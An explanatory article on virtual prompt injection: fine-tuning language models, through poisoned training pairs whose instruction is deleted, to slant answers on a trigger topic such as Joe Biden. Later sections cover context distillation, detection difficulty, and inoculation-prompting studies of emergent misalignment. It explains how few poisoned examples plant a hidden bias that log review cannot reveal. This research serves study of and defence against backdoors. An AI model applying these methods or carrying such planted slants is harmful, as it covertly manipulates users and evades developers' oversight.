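# Fine-tuning a language model to act as if hidden text were in its input

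## What it means for a model to act on text it was not given

A virtual prompt is an instruction that a language model follows even though it isn't in the model's input. Training teaches the model to follow it, usually only when a certain subject or phrase comes up. When someone asks about a chosen subject, the model answers as if the question ended with an extra sentence, such as a request to be critical. It answers other questions normally. Researchers study this mostly as a security problem, because someone who can slip a few examples into a model's training data can plant a virtual prompt without the knowledge of the people who train or use the model. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023; published at NAACL 2024) named the attack virtual prompt injection (VPI).

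### Input and weights

A language model computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. To write an answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chat models work the same way, and they receive the conversation as one sequence of tokens with markers between the messages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the three usual roles for these messages: system, user and assistant. The system message comes first and contains the operator's instructions, which the user normally doesn't see. The book's example tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate.

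The same sequence can also include other text, such as documents that a search tool has fetched. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses "context" to mean all the tokens included when the model generates. The relevant property of context here is that it is text, which anyone with access to the system can log and read.

The other thing that shapes an answer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Training sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model sees huge amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, a paper on removing planted behaviour, write as

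$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $x$ is the input. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

A model that has only been pretrained does little except continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on pairs of instructions and responses. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means any training that starts from a finished model's weights and changes them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. A trainer can also pair a plain question with a response that someone wrote under an extra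 instruction, and leave the instruction out. To lower the loss, the model then has to learn to respond as if the instruction were there.

Fine-tuning need not alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it: $B$, of size $d \times r$, and $A$, of size $r \times k$, where $r$ is small. The layer then computes

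$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

$B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix, which is enough to make a model act on a virtual prompt. Yan and colleagues trained all the weights in their main experiments, on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but used LoRA to plant the behaviour in models with up to 65 billion.

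Whichever method the trainer uses, the change persists in every later conversation, whatever the context contains. People can't read it the way they can read a system message.

### The definition

Yan and colleagues start from the set $X$ of all instructions that a user might type. The attacker picks out a part of it, $X_t$, called the trigger scenario. Since nobody could list every instruction that belongs there, a description in words does the job, for example "discussing Joe Biden". The attacker also writes the virtual prompt $p$, for example "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The model $M$ should then behave as follows:

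$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p, & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sign $\oplus$ means joining the two texts. (The published formula has $X$ where it needs $X_t$, but the sentences around it make the meaning plain.)

In the paper's example, a user types "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan." The question fits the trigger scenario, so the upper line applies, and the model should answer as though the user had added a request for a negative description. The expected answer describes the plan as ambitious but short of the detail it needs to succeed. The same question about Donald Trump's plan falls under the lower line, and the expected answer just states that the plan aimed to repeal and replace the Affordable Care Act. The answer on Biden is ordinary enough that a newspaper columnist could have written it.

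Those two answers are illustrations, but Yan and colleagues also print real ones from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers made by instruction-tuning Meta's Llama. Asked for an overview of Biden's stance on gun violence prevention, ordinary Alpaca replied that he was a strong supporter and listed his proposals. The version with a negative virtual prompt listed several of the same proposals, then added that many critics thought them inadequate and that Biden had not done enough. ChatGPT, which the researchers used to rate sentiment from −5 to +5, gave the ordinary answer +4 and the steered one −2. On a question about foreign policy challenges, though, both models scored 0. The formula describes the attacker's goal, which a trained model achieves on only some questions.

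"As if" refers only to the model's outputs. The definition does not require the sentence $p$ to exist inside the model in any form, and quite different sentences could lead to the same answers. The experiments used milder wording than "Describe Joe Biden negatively", namely an instruction to make the overall sentiment subtly more negative where appropriate.

The formula also doesn't specify which model's "response to $x \oplus p$" is the standard. It could be the same model's response with the sentence actually in its input, or a more capable model's. In the experiments, a stronger OpenAI model, the teacher, wrote the planted answers, and Yan and colleagues treat the teacher's behaviour with the instruction present as the ceiling. The choice of standard matters because a small model might fall well short of its teacher and still follow the planted instruction better than it would follow the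 written one.

In this definition, the hidden instruction, the condition that switches it on, and the way training stores both can vary independently.

Nothing in the formula is malicious in itself, since the hidden instruction can be helpful or harmful. Yan and colleagues planted positive slants as well as negative ones. For requests to write Python code, they planted an instruction to insert a harmless line that prints "pwned!", standing in for malicious code. For reasoning tasks, they planted "Let's think step by step", a helpful instruction that a developer might well want.

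The condition can be a subject, which makes it a semantic trigger, or a particular string in the input, which makes it a fixed-phrase trigger. If $X_t$ covers every possible instruction, the model always acts as if the virtual prompt were present. That is the usual aim of context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it, or a teacher model, would answer with the prompt.

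Yan and colleagues assume a weak attacker, who supplies a small part of the instruction-tuning data but cannot control the training algorithm or how people later run the model. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, assume a strong attacker, who builds the model and controls all of its training. They tried to bias the model on a topic using VPI and two standard training methods: ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

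### Whether to call it a backdoor

Das and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden behaviour, implanted in a model, that specific inputs activate. Whatever activates it is called the trigger. The idea comes from image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names BadNets (2017) as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Its inventors added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the classifier put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen. Early backdoors in language models used rare words as triggers in much the same way.

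In a footnote, Yan and colleagues concede that VPI is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning", and that they use the word "backdoor" loosely. They take the stricter term from *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), which divides poisoning (tampering with training data) into three kinds according to the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse in general. Targeted poisoning causes errors on particular, unaltered inputs. Backdoor poisoning causes errors on inputs that contain a trigger, so the attacker must also get the trigger into the input once the model is in use.

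The footnote is right by that test, because the trigger is the subject of the question itself. A voter who asks about Biden's health plan has added nothing to the question on the attacker's behalf.

The survey lists "semantical triggers" among the kinds of backdoor trigger, but its example differs from the trigger in VPI. The example is a pair of sunglasses added to a photograph of a face, which changes the picture but not who the person is. In VPI the trigger is the subject of the input, so removing Biden from a question about him makes it a different question.

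"Targeted poisoning" also fits awkwardly. Cinà and colleagues and NIST both use the term for attacks on a specific set of inputs that the attacker picks in advance, whereas a trigger scenario covers an unlimited number of inputs. NIST's description of subpopulation poisoning, which affects every input that shares certain features, comes closer. These categories were also developed for classifiers, where misbehaviour means a wrong label, which is a different sort of failure from a slanted paragraph about a politician.

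The looser word, "backdoor," has stuck, and reasonably. Yan and colleagues keep it because the model misbehaves only in a scenario the attacker defines, which is what most people now mean by a backdoor in a language model. Das and colleagues call VPI the state-of-the-art backdoor with a semantic trigger, without qualifying the term.

Researchers still use the word "trigger" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues class VPI as a "triggerless" backdoor, meaning that no inserted token activates it, but they also describe the topic as the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately poisoned models, defines a trigger as a phrase of one or more tokens, yet its test cases include semantic triggers. In one of these, the trigger is "Joe Biden", a name that never occurs in the training data. The inconsistency matters because NIST points out that many defences against backdoors assume a fixed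 pattern, so a defence that works on "triggers" may work only on the kind that someone inserts.

### Who meets the behaviour, and what they can see

When the trigger is a secret phrase, the person who sets off the backdoor is normally the person who planted it, or an accomplice. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), such backdoors survive routine testing because nobody else types the phrase. When the trigger is a topic, everyone who asks about that topic gets the planted behaviour without having done anything to cause it. Yan and colleagues contrast this with jailbreaking, where the user tries to make the model misbehave, and argue that VPI does more social harm because innocent users are far more numerous.

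This reach has a drawback for the attacker. The topic is not secret, so any tester who asks about Biden will get the steered answers. But each answer looks ordinary, which helps hide the attack. Yan and colleagues read through their models' responses and found the bias hard to spot without outside sources. Clean models also have leanings. Unpoisoned Alpaca answered 10% of the test questions about abortion negatively, so one critical answer proves very little. A tester needs many answers, and ideally a clean model to compare them with.

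Inspecting the input doesn't reveal a virtual prompt either, because a complete log of the exchange contains only the user's question and the slanted answer. By contrast, a secret instruction that an operator writes into the system message appears in every logged request, and users can sometimes get the model to recite that message, which security researchers call prompt leaking. An instruction that an attacker hides in a web page also enters the context when the model retrieves the page.

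Yan and colleagues note that virtual prompts could appeal to a model's own developer. A company that wanted to sway public opinion would have reason to prefer a virtual prompt to a written one, because neither prompt leaking nor a review of the logs would expose it. Das and colleagues study this kind of attacker, who publishes the finished model on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face and targets the people who download and use it. This attacker doesn't need to keep the number of poisoned examples small, since there is no honest developer to hide them from. Anyone who suspects a virtual prompt can examine only the weights, the pattern of the model's answers over many questions, and the training data if they can get it.

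## How training moves a prompt from the input into the weights

Fine-tuning a language model on the text of a prompt is the most obvious way to put the prompt into the model's weights, but it often works badly because the model learns to expect that text rather than to act on it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) give a toy example in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A language model that receives the numbers from 1 to 63 as input will confidently predict 64. A model fine-tuned on the same sequence and then given an empty input won't open with 64. It will continue a count that has already begun, but fine-tuning hasn't taught it to start in the middle of one.

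Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed storing a prompt's effect in the model's weights instead of keeping its text in the input, because a long prompt takes up room in the context and requires computation on every request. Their method, context distillation, uses two copies of a model. The teacher receives a prompt $c$ and an input $x$, while the student receives only $x$. Training adjusts the student's weights until its output probabilities match the teacher's. A virtual prompt makes this conditional, so the student has to match a teacher with the prompt on some inputs and a teacher without it on all the others.

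### Measuring the gap between teacher and student

Context distillation minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P_T$ gives the teacher's probabilities, which stay fixed. $P_\theta$ gives the student's, which depend on its weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over the training inputs. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

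$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Suppose a model has written "The plan is" and only two words can follow, "vague" and "ambitious". The teacher, whose prompt asks for a negative tone, gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The student, without the prompt, gives 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence depends on which model comes first:

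$$\text{forward KL: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T\|P_\theta) = 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.1} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 1.07 - 0.32 = 0.75$$

$$\text{reverse KL: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\|P_T) = 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.6} + 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.4} \approx -0.18 + 0.73 = 0.55$$

Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, so it is large when the teacher often uses a word to which the student assigns a low probability, such as "vague" in this example. Reverse KL averages over what the student would write, so it penalises the student for using a word more often than the teacher does, such as "ambitious".

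If a student always wrote "vague", its forward KL would be infinite, because the teacher sometimes writes "ambitious" and this student never does. Its reverse KL would be only 0.51, slightly lower than the original student's. Forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL allows it to concentrate on one answer the teacher is likely to give. Both are zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters most when an exact match isn't possible, for example because the student is a much smaller model.

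### Why sampled answers are enough

Computing the divergence exactly takes the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Often a trainer has only the teacher's finished answers, and these turn out to be sufficient for the forward direction. Writing $y$ for a whole response, the forward KL splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T\|P_\theta) = \underbrace{-\sum_y P_T(y \mid c,x)\ln P_\theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{student's average loss on the teacher's answers}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(P_T)}_{\text{teacher's entropy}}$$

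The entropy measures how varied the teacher's answers are. Training doesn't touch the teacher, so this part is a constant, and lowering the first part lowers the divergence by the same amount. To estimate the first part, a trainer can draw responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the teacher with the prompt present, pair each with its input $x_i$ with the prompt left out, and compute

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

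The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. In the two-word example, the student's average loss on the teacher's words is 1.42 nats. Of that, 0.67 is the teacher's entropy, which would remain even if the student matched the teacher perfectly, and the other 0.75 is the forward KL.

Sampling adds noise. A training example that contains "vague" gives the student a loss of 2.30, and one that contains "ambitious" gives 0.11, so a small sample can mislead. For this reason, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, approximated the teacher's probabilities with 100 sampled tokens at each position instead of using single sampled answers. The equivalence also assumes fair samples. If the trainer keeps only the most negative answers, the student learns to match that selection rather than the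 teacher.

Someone can carry out context distillation without controlling the loss or the training run. They only need to add a prompted model's answers to the training set, leaving out the prompt.

### How much of a prompt survives

Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt made of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They placed the prompt in front of ordinary text and Stack Exchange questions, and used a 52-billion-parameter model to record the probabilities of the fifty most likely next tokens at each position. They then trained models of several sizes to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt. On tests of toxic language, large distilled models behaved much like prompted ones. Paid raters who talked to both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the models slightly worse.

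Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Injection*, proposed a score for such losses. (By "prompt injection" they meant storing a prompt in the weights. The term now usually means an attack that puts text into the input, and the published version of their paper speaks of "fixed input parameterization" instead.) Their score puts the model's result without the prompt at 0 and its result with the prompt at 1:

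$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(0,\; X_{\text{distilled}} - X_{\text{without}})}{X_{\text{with}} - X_{\text{without}}}$$

They assumed that the prompt was new and came with no training inputs, so they trained a separate model to generate inputs that suited it. Given the prompt, the teacher answered these inputs, and the student learned from the answers. With a 220-million-parameter model, this method kept 55% of the effect of a prompt describing a chatbot's persona and about half the effect of one describing a database. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it kept nearly all of the effect of an instruction for working out what a pronoun refers to, but only 8% and 27% on two other reasoning tasks.

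Choi and colleagues blame poor invented inputs for the low scores. Training on the text of the prompt did much better on those two tasks, scoring up to 1.08 and 0.66. The scores for these tasks are unreliable, though. On the one where distillation kept 8%, the written prompt raised accuracy by less than four percentage points, so a small change in accuracy changes the score a lot.

Snell and colleagues used larger models and got more consistent results. They distilled the instructions for ten language tasks, so the student saw only the raw input. Its average score, based on overlap with reference answers, rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. By Choi and colleagues' measure, that is about three quarters of the prompt's effect. Distillation also taught a small model to add eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps, raising its accuracy when answering directly from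 0% to 95%.

One of their smaller experiments comes close to a virtual prompt. The model had to complete negative film reviews. The teacher's prompt included an instruction to end on a positive note, while the student's included only the instruction to complete the review. Distillation raised the student's average positivity score, as rated by GPT-3, from 0.24 to 0.96. The student had learned to add a favourable slant without being told to in its input, although it did so for every review rather than for a chosen subject.

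### Students that write their own answers, and adapters without a training run

In the methods so far, the student learns from text that someone else wrote, but once in use it has to continue its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, its training hasn't prepared it for what comes next. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, address this by having the student write the training responses. At each step the student answers $x$ without the context. The teacher, with the context, then assigns its own probabilities at every position of that answer, and training minimises the reverse KL:

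$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,P_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

If the student favours a token that the prompted teacher thinks unlikely, training makes that token less probable. Ye and colleagues compared this with ordinary context distillation, using system prompts for medical questions and for spotting harmful content. For mathematics, the context was a set of notes that the model had written while solving earlier problems. Some of their accuracy figures, in percent:

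| Model and task | No context | Context in the input | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful content | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |

The distilled models outperformed the same models with the context in their input. This doesn't show that weights hold a prompt better than the context does, because training also exposes the student to problems from the task that the untrained model never saw, as Ye and colleagues point out for the notes. On-policy training also harmed performance on other tasks less than ordinary distillation did. When Ye and colleagues distilled the harmful-content prompt into a 3-billion-parameter model, the version trained on-policy scored about four points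 higher on medical questions than the version trained with ordinary distillation.

An attacker who can only poison a dataset can't use this method, because the student has to write answers during training. The poisoning attack that Yan and colleagues describe therefore corresponds to the forward KL. An attacker who builds the whole model, like the one in Das and colleagues' work, can use either method.

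Both kinds of distillation need a training run for each new prompt. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, remove that step with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It reads the activations that a document produces inside a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and outputs a LoRA adapter. They trained the hypernetwork on the forward KL, averaged over a large collection of documents, so it learned to predict how distilling a document would change the weights. On SQuAD, a reading test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score that the original model got with the passage in its input. On a sample of 100 passages, ordinary distillation took over ten minutes per passage and reached 65%, while the hypernetwork produced each adapter in less than a second and reached 87%.

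*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a hypernetwork that generates the matrices for all layers together instead of one layer at a time. The hypernetwork performs better than earlier ones but still worse than a model that has the document in its input.

These systems mostly store facts, whereas a virtual prompt is an instruction. In one test relevant to this difference, Charakorn and colleagues put the question into the adapter and left the passage in the input, although the hypernetwork had been trained only to store passages. The model's answers contained 59% of the expected words, compared with 19% for the original model when it had the question but not the passage. But the answers were long and rambling, and a model that repeated much of the passage would also include many of the expected words, so it's unclear how much of the question the adapter conveyed.

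### A context that depends on the question

A distilled context can reduce accuracy on unrelated questions. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, trained a separate adapter for each document and had the system select the most suitable one for every question. On common-sense questions that needed no document, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 72.4%. To reduce this interference, they added a gate outside the adapter. The system generates one token with the adapter on, and if the probabilities for that token are too spread out, it turns the adapter off and uses the original model instead. On a smaller model, the gate raised accuracy from 37.3% to 45.6%, close to the original model's 47.8%.

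A model with a virtual prompt has no such gate. The same weights have to hold both the instruction and the condition for applying it, so the condition must come from the training objective. Context distillation can supply it if the context varies with the input. Take the virtual prompt $p$ and the trigger scenario $X_t$ from the definition of VPI, and let

$$c(x) = \begin{cases} p, & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{nothing}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

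Putting $c(x)$ in place of the fixed prompt splits the objective into two terms. If $\pi$ is the share of training inputs that fall inside the trigger scenario, then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in X_t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid x \oplus p)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \notin X_t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

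The first term trains the student to answer questions about, say, Joe Biden as the teacher does with the instruction present. The second trains it to answer everything else as the teacher does without the instruction. When both terms are zero, the student meets the VPI definition exactly.

Yan and colleagues don't give this interpretation of their method, and they liken context distillation only to AutoPoison, an attack whose hidden prompt applies to every input. But their main experiment fits the formula closely. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote both the steered answers and the 52,000 ordinary examples in Alpaca's training data, so both terms have the same teacher. The poisoning rate of 1% makes $\pi$ roughly 0.01. The fit is not exact, because Yan and colleagues replaced ordinary examples at random, and any that mentioned the chosen topic and stayed in the data kept their unsteered answers.

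Even when $\pi$ is 0.01, the ordinary examples needn't cancel the steered ones, because the two terms concern different inputs and a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy both. If the training data contains few questions near the edge of the trigger scenario, the objective barely constrains the model's answers to them, and the outcome depends on how the model generalises.

Snell and colleagues had already added up several distillation losses, each with its own inputs and teacher prompt. The formula above is the case with two losses. One of their experiments shows how readily a model learns a condition from the inputs alone. They numbered four tasks and trained the student to perform the task whose number it saw. In the first version, each number appeared only with its own task's inputs, and the student largely ignored the numbers and went by the inputs. When an input came with a different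 task's number, the student still did the task that usually went with that kind of input, with 61% accuracy. Mixing the inputs across tasks during training reduced this to 16%. Snell and colleagues wanted to prevent this shortcut, but a semantic trigger depends on it, because the subject of the question is the only sign of which behaviour applies.

Another way to get a conditional prompt into the weights is to distil one fixed prompt that contains the condition, such as "If the user asks about Biden, be negative." The result would be the same if the teacher applied the condition perfectly, but teachers don't always do so. When Snell and colleagues distilled prompts that changed a single fact and told the model to leave unrelated facts alone, the teacher scored 58 on the unrelated facts, compared with 80 for the model without the prompt, and the student scored 48. In the two-term objective,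 the teacher gets the prompt only in the trigger scenario, so it can't pass on this kind of error.

### When the original prompt comes back

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that putting the original prompt back into the input often makes a student model less accurate after it has been trained to act as if the prompt were there. They tested 14 combinations of model and task using on-policy distillation, and restoring the prompt lowered accuracy in 8 of them.

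The clearest case is Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions. Before distillation, the prompt raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Of the questions it got right without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong when the prompt was added back.

That last figure, which Wang and colleagues call harm, reached 41.2% on FrozenLake, a small navigation game, but this probably exaggerates the problem. The model played each game once with the prompt and once without, choosing its moves partly at random, so some wins would have turned into losses even if the prompt had no effect. The drop in the overall win rate, from 63.8% to 52.6%, is a better guide. The medical answers involved no random choice. Each setting had only one training run, so the size of any one drop is uncertain.

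Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the objective, which constrains $P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, the student's behaviour without the prompt, but not $P_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)$, its behaviour with the prompt. Training can therefore change the behaviour with the prompt in arbitrary ways. They added a penalty on the difference between the two, which reduced harm in 12 of the 14 settings, and by 7.2 percentage points on average across all 14. Where the written prompt was still useful, the penalty could remove that benefit. In another FrozenLake setting, it cut the win rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%.

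The effect can also go the other way. Charakorn and colleagues found that on two sets of long documents, a model with a document stored in its adapter did slightly better when it could also read the text. They suspect the model loses track of details in a long input, or never sees them because the text is cut short, and relies on its weights instead. They saw no such gain with short passages.

The two-term objective has the same gap, because neither term covers inputs in which someone has actually written $p$. Yan and colleagues added the written instruction only to models without the planted behaviour, so their results don't show whether it would strengthen a virtual prompt, weaken it or do nothing. Typing in a guessed virtual prompt and checking whether the answer changes therefore can't prove or rule out that the instruction is already in the weights.

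### Prompts that are present in training and absent in use

Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues introduced, reverses the arrangement. The trainer includes a prompt during fine-tuning and leaves it out when people use the model, hoping that the model will show an unwanted trait only when the prompt is present. The technique responds to a finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. To prevent this, the trainer adds a system message such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to every bad example. Most of the wider misbehaviour disappears when the message is removed after training.

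The loss here is $-\ln P_\theta(y \mid c, x)$, which trains the model's behaviour with the prompt but does not constrain its behaviour without it, the reverse of context distillation. The good behaviour without the prompt could have two explanations. Training may change the model's general character little because the prompt already accounts for the bad answers. Or the model may learn the bad behaviour in full and tie it to the prompt, which would make the prompt a backdoor trigger.

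An experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter open model, gives some support to the second explanation. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 37.4% of the model's answers to non-medical questions were misaligned. When the "evil assistant" message was present in training but absent in testing, 3.6% were misaligned, about the same as before any fine-tuning. However, the model could still give the bad medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely new answers matched that advice, the model trained with the message scored 0.05 without it and 0.79 with it. The ordinarily fine-tuned model scored 0.77.

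It is harder to tell whether the wider misbehaviour is a hidden trait resurfacing, because the message alone could explain it. Restoring the message brought misaligned answers back to 36.8% on a smaller set of questions, but the same message produced 39.7% in the original model, which had never trained on bad advice.

Irrelevant messages give a cleaner test because they shouldn't provoke bad behaviour by themselves. Another copy of the model was trained on the bad advice with neutral facts as system messages, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." It gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time with no message and 22.6% with one of those facts, while the original model did so 0.2% of the time with the same fact. In this case the behaviour did depend on the prompt, but it didn't require the exact words used in training. New facts about pianos or the Sahara had much the same effect, though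 an instruction to use complete sentences did not. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that cues in the context can bring misalignment back after inoculation, even in a prompt that means the opposite of the original.

These figures come from one base model and one dataset, and the experiment included only one unfamiliar instruction, so it's a guess that the model responds to factual statements in general. If it does, ordinary system messages could trigger the same response, since many state facts such as today's date.

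## How poisoned training examples carry a prompt that never appears in them

In virtual prompt injection, unlike in inoculation prompting, the attacker removes the prompt from the examples before training starts. The model still learns to follow the prompt, even though a developer who searched the poisoned dataset for it would find nothing.

### Building the pairs

Yan and colleagues start by collecting requests that fit the trigger scenario. For Joe Biden, these are ordinary open-ended requests such as "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan." People can write them, though Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT do it. They attach the virtual prompt $p$ to each request $t_i$ and give the two together to the teacher model $M^*$, which writes an answer $r_i$. Then they delete $p$ and pair the answer with the bare request:

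$$D_{\text{VPI}} = \{(t_i, r_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad r_i = M^*(t_i \oplus p)$$

These pairs are mixed in with the ordinary instruction-tuning examples, and the developer trains the model in the usual way. The pairs don't contain a description of the trigger scenario either. All the steered answers are about Biden, but he isn't marked as a special case in any example.

A reviewer who reads one of these pairs sees a fair question and a somewhat opinionated answer. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, call such examples "clean-label", meaning the text is grammatical, makes sense and still answers the question. Their method, AutoPoison, appeared at about the same time and also removes the hidden instruction after the teacher answers.

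Alpaca's training set has about 52,000 examples, so a poisoning rate of 1% means 520 steered pairs, 0.1% means 52 and 0.05% means 26. In Yan and colleagues' tests, 26% of the model's answers about Biden were negative after training with just 26 steered pairs, compared with none from the clean model. Someone who checked 1,000 random training examples would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of those 26.

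### Why the answers are enough

The pairs lack the instruction but still show its effect on the answers. In the earlier two-word example, the prompted teacher wrote "vague" with a probability of 0.6. Suppose that without the prompt it would do so with a probability of 0.1. An answer with "vague" is then six times as likely under the instruction, while an answer with "ambitious" is less than half as likely, so a single pair can point the wrong way. Over many pairs the evidence adds up:

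$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P_T(r_i \mid t_i \oplus p)}{P_T(r_i \mid t_i)}$$

On average, each term equals the KL divergence between the teacher's answers with the prompt and its answers without it, here 0.75 nats. Ten pairs give about 7.5 nats, so the whole set of answers is roughly 1,800 times as likely with the prompt as without it.

Fine-tuning responds to the same difference without computing this sum. Before training on the pairs, the model gives ordinary answers a higher probability, so its loss is highest on the words where the steered answers depart from them. Training on each pair changes the weights to make that pair's answer more likely. The changes specific to one plan or speech vary from pair to pair, while those that favour criticism recur and add up. This account is rough, but the test results are consistent with it. Yan and colleagues limited the overlap in wording between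 the test and training questions, so the model can't simply have been repeating memorised answers.

Poisoning seems to work better when the planted behavior follows a regular pattern. Shu and colleagues tried to make models mention McDonald's, and the effect was stronger when a teacher model had worked the name into its answers than when they inserted "at McDonald's" at random points in existing ones. Yan and colleagues likewise suspect that their "pwned!" line was harder to plant than a slant because it could appear anywhere in the code and was unrelated to the request.

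It also matters that the instruction is absent from the training examples, as *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then did both on unrelated questions. In another run, they added the system message "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing. That model answered in English, though often still in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the message had made the Spanish unsurprising, so training had less to change. In a poisoned pair, nothing in the input accounts for the slant, so training has to change the weights to produce it.

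The model learns the instruction's effect, not necessarily its wording, because different wordings could produce much the same training pairs. Yan and colleagues didn't ask their models to state the rule they had learned, so it's unclear whether a model with a virtual prompt could state it.

Related work suggests that it might. Honovich and colleagues showed models some inputs with their outputs and had them write the instruction that connected the two, as summarised in *Beyond Prediction* (2026). Those examples were in the context, but training can have a similar result. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices that consistently favoured the risky option, some of the models described themselves as risky, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). The models in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) inferred facts that no training document stated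 and used them to answer new kinds of question, such as what people typically eat in a place they knew only indirectly.

### The same hidden prompt with unrelated questions

AutoPoison draws its questions at random from an existing dataset. Shu and colleagues designed it for behaviour that should appear whatever the question, and one of their models listed McDonald's first among famous Swedish companies. Yan and colleagues applied AutoPoison to their own task, keeping the same teacher, virtual prompt and 1% poisoning rate so that only the questions differed. They also trained a model on the on-topic questions with ordinary answers. The table gives the percentage of negative answers on each topic.

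| Pairs added to Alpaca's data | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| On-topic questions, ordinary answers | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
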